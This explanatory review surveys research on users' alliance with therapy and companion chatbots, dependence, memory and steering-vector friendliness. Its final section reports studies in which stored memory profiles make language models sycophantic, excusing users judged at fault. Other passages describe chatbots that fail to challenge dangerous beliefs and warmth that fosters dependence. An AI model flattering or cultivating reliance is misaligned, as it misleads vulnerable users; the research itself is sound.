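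Friendly design doesn't always strengthen the bond between user and coach. *Human cues in eHealth to promote lifestyle change* tested a text-based coach with visual human cues, relational ones, both or neither. Alliance scores did not differ significantly between the four versions, though the groups were small. People with a better alliance stayed with the program longer, but those whose coach had visual cues completed sessions on a median of only 6 or 7 days, compared with 14 to 16 days for the others.

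### Therabot and the waiting list

Laura's users could only choose from the options in the script. Researchers at Dartmouth College developed Therabot, a language model further trained on therapy dialogues that experts had prepared. Users write to it freely, and the software sends the model the conversation history with each new message. The 2025 trial randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to Therabot or a waiting list. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

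Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports average reductions of 51% in symptoms of depression, 31% in anxiety, and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These figures measure users' change from the start of the trial, and people on the waiting list improved too. According to the National Elf Service's critical appraisal of the trial, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, depression scores fell over eight weeks by 7.9 points among users of the chatbot, Therabot, and by 4.2 points on the waiting list, so more than half of the users' improvement would probably have happened anyway. The remaining 3.7 points are still a worthwhile benefit, and the effects on anxiety and weight concerns, at 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, were medium to large by the usual rule of thumb.

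Users gave Therabot an average alliance score of 3.59 on the WAI-SR, which runs from 1 to 5. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, the Dartmouth centre behind the trial, considers this similar to scores in ordinary outpatient therapy. People used the program for about six hours on average and sent 260 messages, and use rose at times such as the middle of the night. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend".

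The Therabot trial can't show whether the program worked because people formed an alliance with it. Participants were randomly assigned to Therabot or a waiting list, but not to a stronger or weaker alliance, and people on the waiting list had no helper to rate. Several other things could have helped Therabot's users, with or without an alliance. They had techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, daily reminders and somewhere to write at any hour, and they knew they had been given a new treatment. Staff also read the program's replies, stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate answers. About a quarter of participants were already in some other treatment.

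A fairer test would give the comparison group something active to do, as the Dartmouth centre recommends. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes*, assigned 977 university students to a conversational AI, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. The AI reduced anxiety more than either alternative, and its advantage remained three months later. It also reduced depression compared with the waiting list. These results make it harder to attribute the benefits of such programs to attention alone. But a private conversation with a program differs from a therapy group in many ways besides the alliance.

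Chatbots seem to help at least modestly on average. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pooled 21 studies of adolescents and young adults and found that chatbots lowered distress by 0.35 standard deviations compared with control groups. To find out whether alliance contributes to this effect, researchers have to compare different chatbots or different users.

### A better listener with the same bond

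Woebot is a program that teaches cognitive behavioural therapy exercises in short chats. Its maker compared a version that follows fixed rules with one that uses a language model to interpret and respond to what people write. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 160 adults who each used one version for two weeks.

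Users confirmed the language-model version's summaries of their problems 98% of the time, against 69% for the rules-based version. The bond users reported differed little between the two. On a scale from 1 to 5, users of the language-model version rated it 3.8 after three days, and users of the rules-based version rated it 3.6. After two weeks, both groups rated it 3.9.

Feeling understood is supposed to be part of the bond, so such a gain in understanding should have raised it. People may have responded to Woebot's friendly character, which was the same in both versions, or a few general statements about liking and respect may not measure how well a program understands someone's problem. The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference. It also used an early language model behind strict filters, and the company that makes Woebot paid for the research and employed the researchers.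 The researchers did not measure symptoms, so the trial can't show whether the bond with either version is related to recovery.

This suggests that a scripted chatbot can reach a bond score near 4 in only three days. If so, persistent memory may add less to the score than designers expect, at least in the first weeks.

### Whether the alliance predicts improvement

The correlation of 0.275 that Flückiger and colleagues found for therapy at a distance came from treatments involving a human therapist. There is much less evidence about chatbots. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* found that most of the trials it reviewed measured satisfaction or ease of use, not the alliance. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler's *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (November 2026) still described the evidence on alliance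 and longer-term outcomes as limited.

*Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention* (Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent study, and it also brings together the earlier research. The researchers analysed data from 117 adults with cancer who used CanRelax, an app that teaches relaxation and mindfulness. A scripted chatbot called Lumy coached them every week, used their nicknames, celebrated their successes and adapted its sessions to previous ones. Participants rated the alliance after four weeks, and the researchers compared these ratings with distress after ten weeks.

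A better alliance was associated with less distress (a correlation of −0.18) after adjustment for initial distress, age, sex and how much people had expected the app to help, though the confidence interval only just reached zero. The correlation is similar in size to the 0.22 for early alliance ratings in human therapy, and it accounts for about 3% of the variation in distress. Agreement on tasks (−0.20) and goals (−0.19) significantly predicted lower distress, but the bond (−0.10) did not.

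Users nonetheless rated the bond highest, at 4.04 out of 5, compared with 3.46 for goals and 2.79 for tasks. Their belief in the exercises predicted how they would feel six weeks later better than their liking for Lumy did. Schläpfer and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis that found the same pattern in digital programs with human guidance, and studies of unguided programs in which task agreement was the strongest predictor. These results and similar findings in depression treatment give designers a reason to care more about whether users find the work sensible than about whether they feel close to the software.

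The evidence is not conclusive. At least a quarter of CanRelax users gave the bond the highest possible score, and a measure can't predict much when so many people share the same value. The estimates for bond and tasks also overlap widely. The researchers adjusted for distress at the beginning but not at week four, so people may have rated the exercises more highly because they had already improved by then. More than half of the original data sets lacked the follow-up information needed for the analysis.

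Another trial suggests that human support may matter. *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance* compared internet programs with video support, text support and no support. With video support, people who began with a better alliance had fewer depressive symptoms a month after treatment. In the other two groups, alliance did not consistently predict outcomes, which the researchers had not expected.

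### Intimacy with a therapy app

Researchers at the University of Sussex viewed emotional bonds with chatbots more favourably, saying that therapy was "more successful" when people developed emotional intimacy with the chatbot. They studied feedback from 4,000 users of Wysa, a therapy chatbot that some NHS services offer to patients on waiting lists. According to Health Tech World's *AI therapy works best when patients feel emotionally connected to chatbot* (2025), users often called the app a friend, companion or therapist, and occasionally a partner.

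The researchers describe the process as a loop. A user discloses something personal and feels safe, grateful and free from judgement. The user's thinking then begins to shift, they gain confidence and energy, and the growing closeness makes it easier to disclose more. Runyu Shi, one of the researchers, warned that vulnerable people may get stuck in a "self-fulfilling loop" if the chatbot fails to challenge dangerous perceptions. For example, if a man tells the app that his colleagues are plotting against him and it answers only with sympathy, he may feel understood and come back to say more, but be no closer to seeing a doctor.

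Both forms of the loop are plausible, but feedback can't show that intimacy caused the success. People who feel better have more reason to call an app their friend, and people who gave up after two days may have left no feedback.

A randomised trial of the same app makes the favourable half look less certain. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* assigned 76 patients waiting for NHS talking therapy to either Wysa or a control group. Over 12 weeks, depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Thirty patients dropped out of contact and results varied greatly between patients, so the trial could have missed a real benefit. But many patients in the Wysa group may have improved for reasons unrelated to the app, and some of them would no doubt have thanked it even so.

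### Loneliness and dependence

General assistants and companion chatbots aren't designed to treat an illness, so researchers who test them tend to measure people's social lives instead of their symptoms. An advantage over the therapy trials is that these researchers also ask about dependence.

The largest such trial comes from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The trial used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since superseded. OpenAI separately analysed data from its platform.

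On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Since everyone used ChatGPT, nobody can tell whether it caused either change or whether something else did, such as the season or the holidays.

Random assignment allows comparisons between versions, and some results are counterintuitive. People who talked about personal matters became a little lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Participants who used either voice were less dependent than those who used text, and those who used the engaging voice were the least dependent. However, these comparisons control for time spent with the chatbot, which the voices affected. Participants spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, so the adjustment removes part of the voices' effect. The advantages of voice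 also faded among those who used it most.

The best-known finding is that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so talking time was not randomised. Fang and colleagues controlled for initial loneliness, but a woman whose relationship ended in the second week could well have talked more and felt lonelier because of the breakup.

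"Emotional dependence" in this trial covers separation distress and the feeling of needing the chatbot, which is closer to attachment than to dependence in the stricter sense. Scores were also low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

In an exploratory analysis, however, participants who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it at the end, as were those who saw it as a friend. Therapy researchers would count trust as a sign of a good bond, but designers want to avoid dependence. Participants who felt that the chatbot recognised their troubles and showed concern socialised slightly more with other people. Trust and a sense of being understood are both parts of the bond, but they may carry different risks.

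*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a comparison group, which the larger trial lacked. The researchers assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

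The averages may hide differences between people. Those who most wanted company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano propose that wanting company leads people to see Replika as humanlike, which in turn increases its effect on their relationships. But they did not randomly assign anyone to see Replika as humanlike, and their main measure of impact does not distinguish help from harm. On a scale where 4 is neutral, someone who answers 2 because Replika harmed a friendship counts the same as someone who answers 6 because it helped.

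The two trials give some reassurance about short daily conversations over three or four weeks. They don't cover users who have confided in the same assistant for two years, or people who sought out a companion themselves. The participants in these trials talked to a chatbot because researchers had asked them to.

### What the questionnaire measures when the helper is a program

*Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of earlier reviews, reports an average WAI-SR score for chatbots of about 3.4 out of 5 overall and 3.8 for the bond, close to scores in therapy with a human. Researchers and companies often present such figures as evidence that people can form a real alliance with software, which assumes that the questionnaire measures the same thing with chatbots as with human therapists.

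Alliance ratings taken very early may not show whether a user and a chatbot work well together. *A Therapeutic Conversational Agent (Solace) for Management of Chronic Pain* describes a trial in which people reported a strong alliance after a conversation that could be as short as 25 minutes. A patient might like a therapist after half a session, but could hardly know yet whether they worked well together. The bond scores for Woebot, taken after three days, are open to the same doubt.

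Researchers also have to reword the alliance questionnaire. Laura's users could agree that she understood them "at least in the best way she can", a qualifier that makes it easier to say yes. In the CanRelax study, the statements about goals and tasks referred to the app and those about the bond referred to Lumy. Users were in effect rating a set of exercises and a cartoonish coach, whereas a patient rates one therapist throughout. This may partly explain why the results for the bond differed so clearly from those for goals and tasks.

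Agreement on goals also means something different. CanRelax users chose for themselves how many exercises to do, so a high score for goals did not reflect the kind of negotiation found in therapy.

The scores are still informative. In the CanRelax data, answers about tasks and goals predicted later distress to some extent, which would be unlikely if users were only being polite. The questionnaire gives better evidence when researchers use it to compare two versions of one program, with the same wording and similar users, as in the trials of Laura and Woebot. It gives much weaker evidence that a chatbot has matched human therapists, because someone who gives an app 4 out of 5 for caring may be comparing it with other apps.

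## Experiments that turn memory on and off

In two large trials, researchers randomly assigned people to an assistant that remembered their earlier conversations or to the same model without memory. This design isolates the effect of memory, which the study of Laura, the exercise coach, could not do because her friendlier version also made more use of what it had stored. In both trials, people clearly noticed when the assistant was tailored to them, but memory had little detectable effect on how they felt about the assistant.

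### A dial for friendliness

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes the longer trial. Researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute recruited 2,028 British adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender and race. Participants talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They earned a fixed hourly wage, and about nine in ten of those who started completed the trial.

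The researchers independently randomized how warm or cold the model was, whether it had memory, and what topic participants discussed. Some participants talked about personal matters such as health, work and relationships, and others debated UK policy.

To control the model's manner, the researchers used a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and reworks them many times before it produces the next word. A steering vector is a pattern in those numbers that goes with a particular trait. Adding the pattern strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait:

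adjusted activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

Kirk and colleagues trained a vector for relationship-seeking behaviour and controlled its effect with a multiplier, λ, set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 1, the model joked, expressed emotions, talked about itself as if it had lived a life, and showed a personal interest in the user. At 0 its behaviour was unchanged, and at −1 it was cold and formal.

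A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but its strength is hard to adjust in small steps, and a user can talk a model out of it. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations at different settings of λ. To them, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose. Its replies stayed coherent. The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, so the researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model much smaller than the leading ones.

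They also compared these settings with ordinary assistants by scoring 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. The typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as the steered model at a λ of 0.28, roughly halfway between the unmodified and moderately friendly versions.

In the memory group, another model, GPT-4o, summarised each conversation. The summary covered facts about the user, their preferences and emotions, any advice the assistant had given, and anything the assistant had said about itself. From the second day, the software added these summaries to the assistant's instructions, along with an instruction to use them. For everyone else, the assistant began each conversation with no information from earlier ones.

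### Attachment to the friendlier versions

Every Friday, participants rated their attachment to the AI on scales from 0 to 100. The main comparison is between the two friendlier settings and the two colder ones. People who had a friendlier version felt sadder that the week's conversations were over (6.0 points), which is the trial's measure of separation distress. They also felt more understood by the AI and connected to it (10.3 points), and slightly more comfortable sharing personal thoughts (2.5 points).

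Reliance was 2.7 points higher with the friendlier versions. The measure combined wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and having used its information or advice, so it counts as reliant both someone who took a sensible suggestion about a job interview and someone who could no longer decide anything alone.

Attachment was strongest at the moderate friendliness setting of 0.5 and weaker at the maximum. Kirk and colleagues suggest that programs put people off when they overdo displays of emotion and claims of human experience. This finding offers little reassurance, because ordinary assistants in 2025 were already closer to the moderate setting than to the maximum.

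What people talked about affected some outcomes more than the AI's manner did. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance on the AI than those who debated policy, and 6.7 points higher on comfort confiding in it. The gap in reliance grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Separation distress was only 1.9 points higher, which could be chance. The friendly manner seems to have mainly affected how people felt about the AI, while personal topics mainly affected what they used it for.

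At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time, and 44% chose to do it. This rate did not differ significantly on average between the friendlier and colder versions. But a goodbye doesn't always indicate affection. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings, and the researchers suspect that many were just curious how it would respond.

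### Liking less and wanting more

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a long-time smoker may get little pleasure from a cigarette and still crave the next one. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this split in their participants.

The measure of liking was how likeable and engaging people found the AI after each conversation. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people found the friendlier versions less engaging than before and the colder ones more so. Ratings of helpfulness didn't differ between friendly and cold versions at any stage.

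Separation distress, the main measure of wanting, rose by about 1.9 points a week overall and slightly faster with the friendlier versions. At the end, people who had used a friendlier version also reported a nearly 6-point stronger intention to seek companionship from AI in future.

Falling excitement and rising attachment are normal in a good marriage, so this pattern isn't alarming in itself. But married people who get along also tend to understand each other better over time, whereas in this trial the sense of being understood and connected fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the friendlier versions. Four weeks with a friendlier AI didn't improve people's emotional or social health. The friendlier AI did improve their mood just after a conversation, but that benefit shrank over the month.

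The evidence for wanting is weaker than the evidence for liking. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI, and people can be sad that something is ending without craving more of it. If the trial had run for eight weeks instead of four, the rise might have come in the eighth week.

The researchers also followed each participant's own trend. About 23% came to like the AI less while growing sadder about the end of conversations, which the paper treats as a sign of dependency. That share is easy to misread. An earlier version of the paper gives the full split:

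| | Sadness at endings rose | Sadness at endings fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liking fell | 23.4% | 19.1% |

Sadness rose in 68.2% of participants and liking fell in 42.5%. If these trends were unrelated, 29% of participants would show both by chance (0.682 × 0.425), which is more than the 23.4% who did. The classification also counts a tiny drop in liking the same as a large one. These results therefore don't show that a quarter of users were becoming dependent in any ordinary sense.

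Comparisons between the randomly assigned groups are more informative. Kirk and colleagues express them as a number needed to harm, which medical researchers use to say how many people must be exposed to a risk for one more of them to suffer harm:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected in the exposed group − share affected in the comparison group)

If a side effect appears in 25% of patients on a drug and 20% of patients on a placebo, the difference is 0.05 and the number is 1/0.05, or 20. In this trial, the number was 23 for friendlier versions compared with colder ones, and also 23 for personal topics compared with political ones. It was 11 for people who had both a friendlier version and personal topics compared with people who had neither, a difference of about 9 percentage points. In the earlier version of the paper, the three numbers were 20, 28 and 12, so small changes in the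 analysis change them somewhat.

"Harm" is too strong a word here, because the researchers counted people whose liking fell while their sadness rose, and did not show that these people were worse off than others. The trial does suggest that there was no benefit on average, which is one mark of dependence in the stricter sense. The researchers think the most likely harm in a general population is that conversations with AI replace healthier activities.

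### What memory added

Participants whose AI had memory gave an average of 83.6 out of 100 when asked whether it seemed to remember their previous conversations, compared with 33.0 for those whose AI had none. But they did not find the AI more likeable, engaging or helpful than the other group did.

Memory did have a small effect on what people thought the AI was. People whose AI had memory placed it 3.0 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend (confidence interval 0.5 to 5.5), though most people still considered it more of a tool. AI assistants also seemed 4.5 points more conscious to them. The table compares these effects with those of manner and topic. All figures are points out of 100, and a dash means that the paper's text gives no separate figure.

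| | Friendlier manner, compared with colder | Personal topics, compared with political | Memory, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 | no clear effect |
| Helpful | no clear effect | −4.3 | no clear effect |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 | no clear effect | – |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | +3.5 | – |
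| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 | – |
| Comfort with self-disclosure | +2.5 | +6.7 | – |
| More a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 | +3.0 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 | +4.5 |

A friendly manner did about five times as much as memory to make the AI seem like a friend. For the remaining outcomes, Kirk and colleagues say only in general terms that memory improved "some markers of relational health" but mostly had no effect.

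The estimate of memory's effect on separation distress should have a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, because the comparison of topics had that margin and also divided participants into two almost equal groups. The trial would almost certainly have detected a 6-point increase, which is what the friendlier manner produced, but it could easily have missed an increase of 2 points.

The results may be weak partly because a friendly manner already creates the impression of memory. Among participants whose AI had no memory, those given a friendlier version rated it 13 points higher for remembering them. Someone who is asked "how have you been holding up?" may assume that the speaker knows what they have been going through.

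The trial's conversations also offered few chances for memory to be useful. Half of the participants debated policy, where it hardly matters whether the AI knows about a user's divorce. The others chose from a list of 25 personal topics, so many of them may have discussed a different problem each day. The woman with the abandoned sleep diary and the unsent letter needs an assistant that can keep track of one problem for weeks. This trial can't show whether memory would make an assistant more helpful to her.

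### Five days of relationship advice

Google DeepMind ran a trial focused on personalization. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 992 people who asked a language model for advice about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The assigned topics included setting boundaries, dealing with an old hurt and planning a difficult conversation.

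All participants first completed a long questionnaire about their personality, values, work, hobbies and recent life events. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups. In the control group, the model started with no information about the user. In the memory group, it received a running summary of the previous days' conversations. In the survey group, it received the same description of the user every day, drawn from the questionnaire. The survey group makes it possible to separate the effect of having information about a user from the effect of remembering past conversations, because its model had detailed information from the start but carried nothing over from one conversation to the next.

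Participants noticed both kinds of personalization and rated the two personalized versions as knowing them considerably better than the control version did. But most of the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance did not differ between groups. People with a personalized model did not feel closer to it or describe their conversations as deeper or more intimate, and they regretted sharing information no more or less than others did.

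Over-reliance didn't differ either, though the test was strange. After the last conversation, participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip, expecting to earn ten cents for each valid one. They could open a window with 20 suggestions from an AI assistant, ten of which were supposedly impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. The researchers counted how many impossible suggestions each person copied. Memory raised the number by 0.12, well within the range of chance.

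The test has two weaknesses. Some of the "impossible" uses are possible; for example, a magnetised steel paperclip can serve as a compass needle. Accepting a stranger's uses for a paperclip is also very different from accepting a trusted assistant's advice to leave one's husband. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether memory makes people follow bad personal advice.

### How much closeness memory could still add

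Participants rated how close they felt to the AI by choosing one of seven pictures of two overlapping circles, one for themselves and one for the AI. Averaged over the five days, closeness was 4.18 in the memory group, 4.22 in the survey group and 4.16 in the control group. A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, so it helps to work out which effects the trial rules out.

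Akbulut and colleagues report a difference of 0.025 between memory and control, and a z value of 0.193. The z value is the difference divided by its standard error, so the rest follows:

standard error = 0.025 ÷ 0.193 ≈ 0.13

95% confidence interval = 0.025 ± 1.96 × 0.13 ≈ −0.23 to +0.28

Memory could thus have reduced closeness by up to about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale, or increased it by slightly more than a quarter. Even in the control group, closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day, so memory increased it by at most about as much as two extra days of conversation. With about 330 people in each group, the published margins imply that average closeness typically varied by about 1.7 points between participants, roughly six times the largest plausible benefit of memory.

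This rules out a large effect within five days, but not one that builds up slowly. The assistant has nothing to remember on the first day and more after each conversation, so much of a five-day average comes from days when the summary was empty or short. Closeness grew 0.03 points a day faster with memory than without it (confidence interval about −0.03 to +0.09). At the upper end of that range, closeness would grow 60% faster with memory, and the difference could be considerable after several months. Nobody knows whether the growth would continue that long. In Kirk's trial, the sense of connection was falling after the first week.

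A design flaw also makes the result for memory harder to interpret. From the first day, the model in both personalized groups had extra instructions to tailor its replies subtly, using relevant details. It also had instructions to match the user's tone and avoid escalating emotions, a rule that does not appear in the control group's published instructions. Any difference between the memory and control groups could come from the memory, the instructions or both.

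One result suggests that the instructions mattered. After the first conversation, people in the memory group were less willing than the control group to act on the advice they had received, by 0.34 points out of 7. The model had nothing to remember yet, so memory can't have been the cause. The researchers suggest that people may resist advice from a model that seems to know them too soon. That could explain the similar result in the survey group, where the model had a lot of information about people on the first day, but it doesn't explain the result in the memory group. A control group with the same instructions and an empty summary would have shown whether the instructions were the cause.

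The flaw is probably less serious for closeness. The memory and control groups reported almost the same closeness after the first day, so nothing indicates that the instructions pushed people away and hid a benefit of memory.

### Suggestions, confidences and advice from friends

The groups did differ on a few tests that Akbulut and colleagues had not specified in advance. When researchers run many tests, about one in twenty will look significant even if there is no real effect. The team corrected for this in their planned tests but not in most of the others, so these results are leads for further research.

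In the paperclip task, people in the memory group accepted 0.48 more of the ten plausible suggestions than the control group, with a confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.90. If the effect is real, memory may have made people more willing to use an assistant's help in general. That isn't over-reliance, because the suggestions were good and participants expected to be paid for them. It might be a benefit, as long as people keep rejecting bad suggestions.

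Memory may also have increased self-disclosure. A language model counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts that participants shared. The count rose from day to day in all groups, and rose faster with memory. It averaged 3.34 in the memory group and 3.04 in the control group, a difference of about 10% that just missed statistical significance after correction for three comparisons. The extra disclosures were mainly opinions and personal experiences.

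People in the memory group didn't report deeper conversations, so they may have told the assistant more without noticing. But a count of disclosures doesn't separate confessions from trivial remarks. There is also an innocent explanation, since an assistant with a record of yesterday's quarrel can ask how it ended, which gives the user more to tell. Telling more would usually be a good sign in therapy, but in a commercial product it also gives the company more information about the user.

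Some other uncorrected results point away from greater attachment. After the five days, people in the memory group were slightly less likely than the control group to agree that it is acceptable to seek advice or emotional care from chatbots. If memory were drawing people into a relationship, the memory group would probably have been more likely to agree.

The results on human advisers are less dramatic than they have been made out to be. Before and after the trial, participants rated how comfortable they would be asking an acquaintance, a friend, an expert and a chatbot for personal advice. At the end, they were most comfortable with the chatbot. In their discussion, Akbulut and colleagues write that comfort with human advisers fell in the control and memory groups but stayed stable in the survey group. They suggest that a model with a questionnaire feels like a machine, while one that recalls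 an earlier conversation feels more like a person and so competes with friends.

Only part of this remains significant after the correction. The survey group was 0.30 points out of 7 more comfortable than the control group with asking experts. The difference for friends, 0.25 points, was not significant, and the memory group did not differ significantly from the control group on any of the human advisers. The idea that memory makes an assistant compete with friends is therefore a guess. Every group used AI during the five days, so the trial also can't show that the conversations reduced anyone's comfort with human advice.

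The chatbot's high ratings also have a simpler explanation. The first questionnaire asked about "an AI chatbot" in general, but the second asked about the one participants had just used for five days. People may well be more comfortable with an adviser they know than with a therapist they have never met.

### Companion or stranger

The model in the DeepMind trial also had instructions not to reveal that it held a summary of past conversations, so the trial tested unannounced memory. An assistant could instead announce that it remembers, quote what the user told it last week, or promise to forget. A few smaller experiments suggest that it matters which of these an assistant does.

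*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) compared two chatbots that asked the same questions but introduced themselves differently. One called itself a friendly companion that would remember what people shared and get to know them. The other called itself a friendly stranger that would not remember anything and so could stay free of judgement. Each participant talked to one of the chatbots in two sessions over two days, one about harmless subjects such as films and cooking, and the other about loneliness and lost relationships.

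The result depended on which subject came first. When the first session was about loneliness, people felt more comfortable opening up to the stranger. When it was about hobbies, the difference in comfort disappeared, and people enjoyed the companion more and were more eager to continue. Some participants valued the stranger's anonymity, and some found the companion intrusive unless they had first got to know it through easy questions.

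The same thing happens on trains, where passengers sometimes tell a stranger things they have never told their family, because they won't meet again. The pattern also fits Bordin's view that a sensitive task requires more trust. People need to trust a listener who remembers before they confide in it, and they need less trust if the listener forgets. An assistant that remembers from the first message may therefore discourage people who arrive with something painful to discuss.

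The experiment tested descriptions of memory more than memory itself. The companion's users could see their previous conversation above the new one, but the chatbot followed a script and did not use what they had told it. The word "companion" suggests warmth as well as memory, so the effects of manner and memory are again hard to separate. A company would have to keep a promise like the stranger's, but the researchers did not fully do so. They stored both groups' messages for technical checks and word counts, although they did not read them.

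Cox and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment on chatbots that openly refer to what a user wrote in a previous session. These references made the conversation more engaging but raised privacy concerns. The memory in the DeepMind trial was discreet, which may be why the trial found no increase in closeness or unease. The memory and control groups did not differ significantly in how creepy they found the model.

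### Memory, manner and repeated exposure

Manner has the strongest evidence of the three. Kirk's trial assigned it at random, and it changed attachment, liking and the sense of having a friend more than memory changed any outcome. A designer who wants to limit emotional attachment would probably achieve more by removing claims of feelings and personal investment than by removing memory. The topic also matters, particularly for reliance, but users choose it rather than designers.

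Repeated exposure was associated with changes at least as large as those from memory. In the DeepMind trial, closeness, perceived competence and usefulness all rose over five days, whether or not the model was personalized. Kirk and colleagues also ran a parallel study in which 1,506 other people talked to the AI once. A friendly manner had no effect on these people's interest in AI companionship a month later, but it did affect interest among people who had four weeks of conversations. Of those who talked to the AI once, 28% chose to say goodbye, compared with 44% of those who talked to it for the full month.

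But neither trial assigned the number of conversations at random. The people in Kirk's two studies came from the same pool but signed up separately. In the DeepMind trial, the topics became more personal in the order the paper lists them, from the ideal relationship to a difficult conversation the participant needed to have. People might have reported deeper conversations on the fifth day than on the first even if they had talked to a different chatbot each time.

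The two trials' results also seem to conflict on the effect of exposure. Closeness rose in the DeepMind trial, while the sense of understanding and connection fell in Kirk's. Timing may explain the difference, because Kirk's participants first rated their attachment on the Friday of the first week, after as many daily conversations as the DeepMind trial had in total. People may grow closer to an assistant for several days and then lose some of that feeling once the novelty wears off.

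Memory ranks last on this evidence, with small effects on whether people see the AI as a friend and as conscious, and possibly on how much they tell it. This equally weakens the claims that memory by itself makes people attached and that it builds an alliance by itself. Neither trial measured agreement on goals and tasks. The closest measures were ratings of helpfulness and usefulness, and memory did not improve either.

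In both trials, the researchers paid people to come back every day, so memory could not affect how often they returned. This limitation matters more for testing memory than for testing manner. Outside a trial, the woman who sleeps badly might give up on an assistant that asks about her coffee for the third time, but return for months to one that remembers her sister. If memory works mainly by bringing people back, its effects would appear as effects of exposure, and trials that fix the number of conversations would miss them.

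## Tests of what stored memories do to a model's answers

Memory can change what an assistant writes even if users don't feel closer to it. To measure this change, researchers can ask a model the same question with and without a user's history or profile and compare the answers. They don't need to recruit people for a new trial, and they can repeat the test thousands of times with different models and memories. The comparison shows whether memory makes a model more agreeable or less accurate, but not what a person would do after reading the answer.

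### Advice with and without a memory profile

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask one. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person behaved badly in all ten. The models answered each dilemma under three conditions: with no history, with a student's full conversations, and with a short memory profile that a model had written from those conversations.

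Another model, GPT-4o, classified the answers. An answer counted as sycophantic only if nothing in it suggested that the user had done anything wrong, so one with even a mild criticism, such as "you could have called her first", did not count. In a sample of 300 answers, GPT-4o's labels matched the majority of three human raters about 82% of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
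|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the user in about three answers out of ten without a memory profile and in more than seven with one. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, did not change significantly, so memory doesn't always cause this increase.

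For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the long conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize that came with the profile mattered more than the information about the student. Some of their other results support this. Models that understood a student's personality better were not significantly more sycophantic. Three models also became 5 to 15 points more sycophantic after long, artificial conversations that contained nothing about any user.

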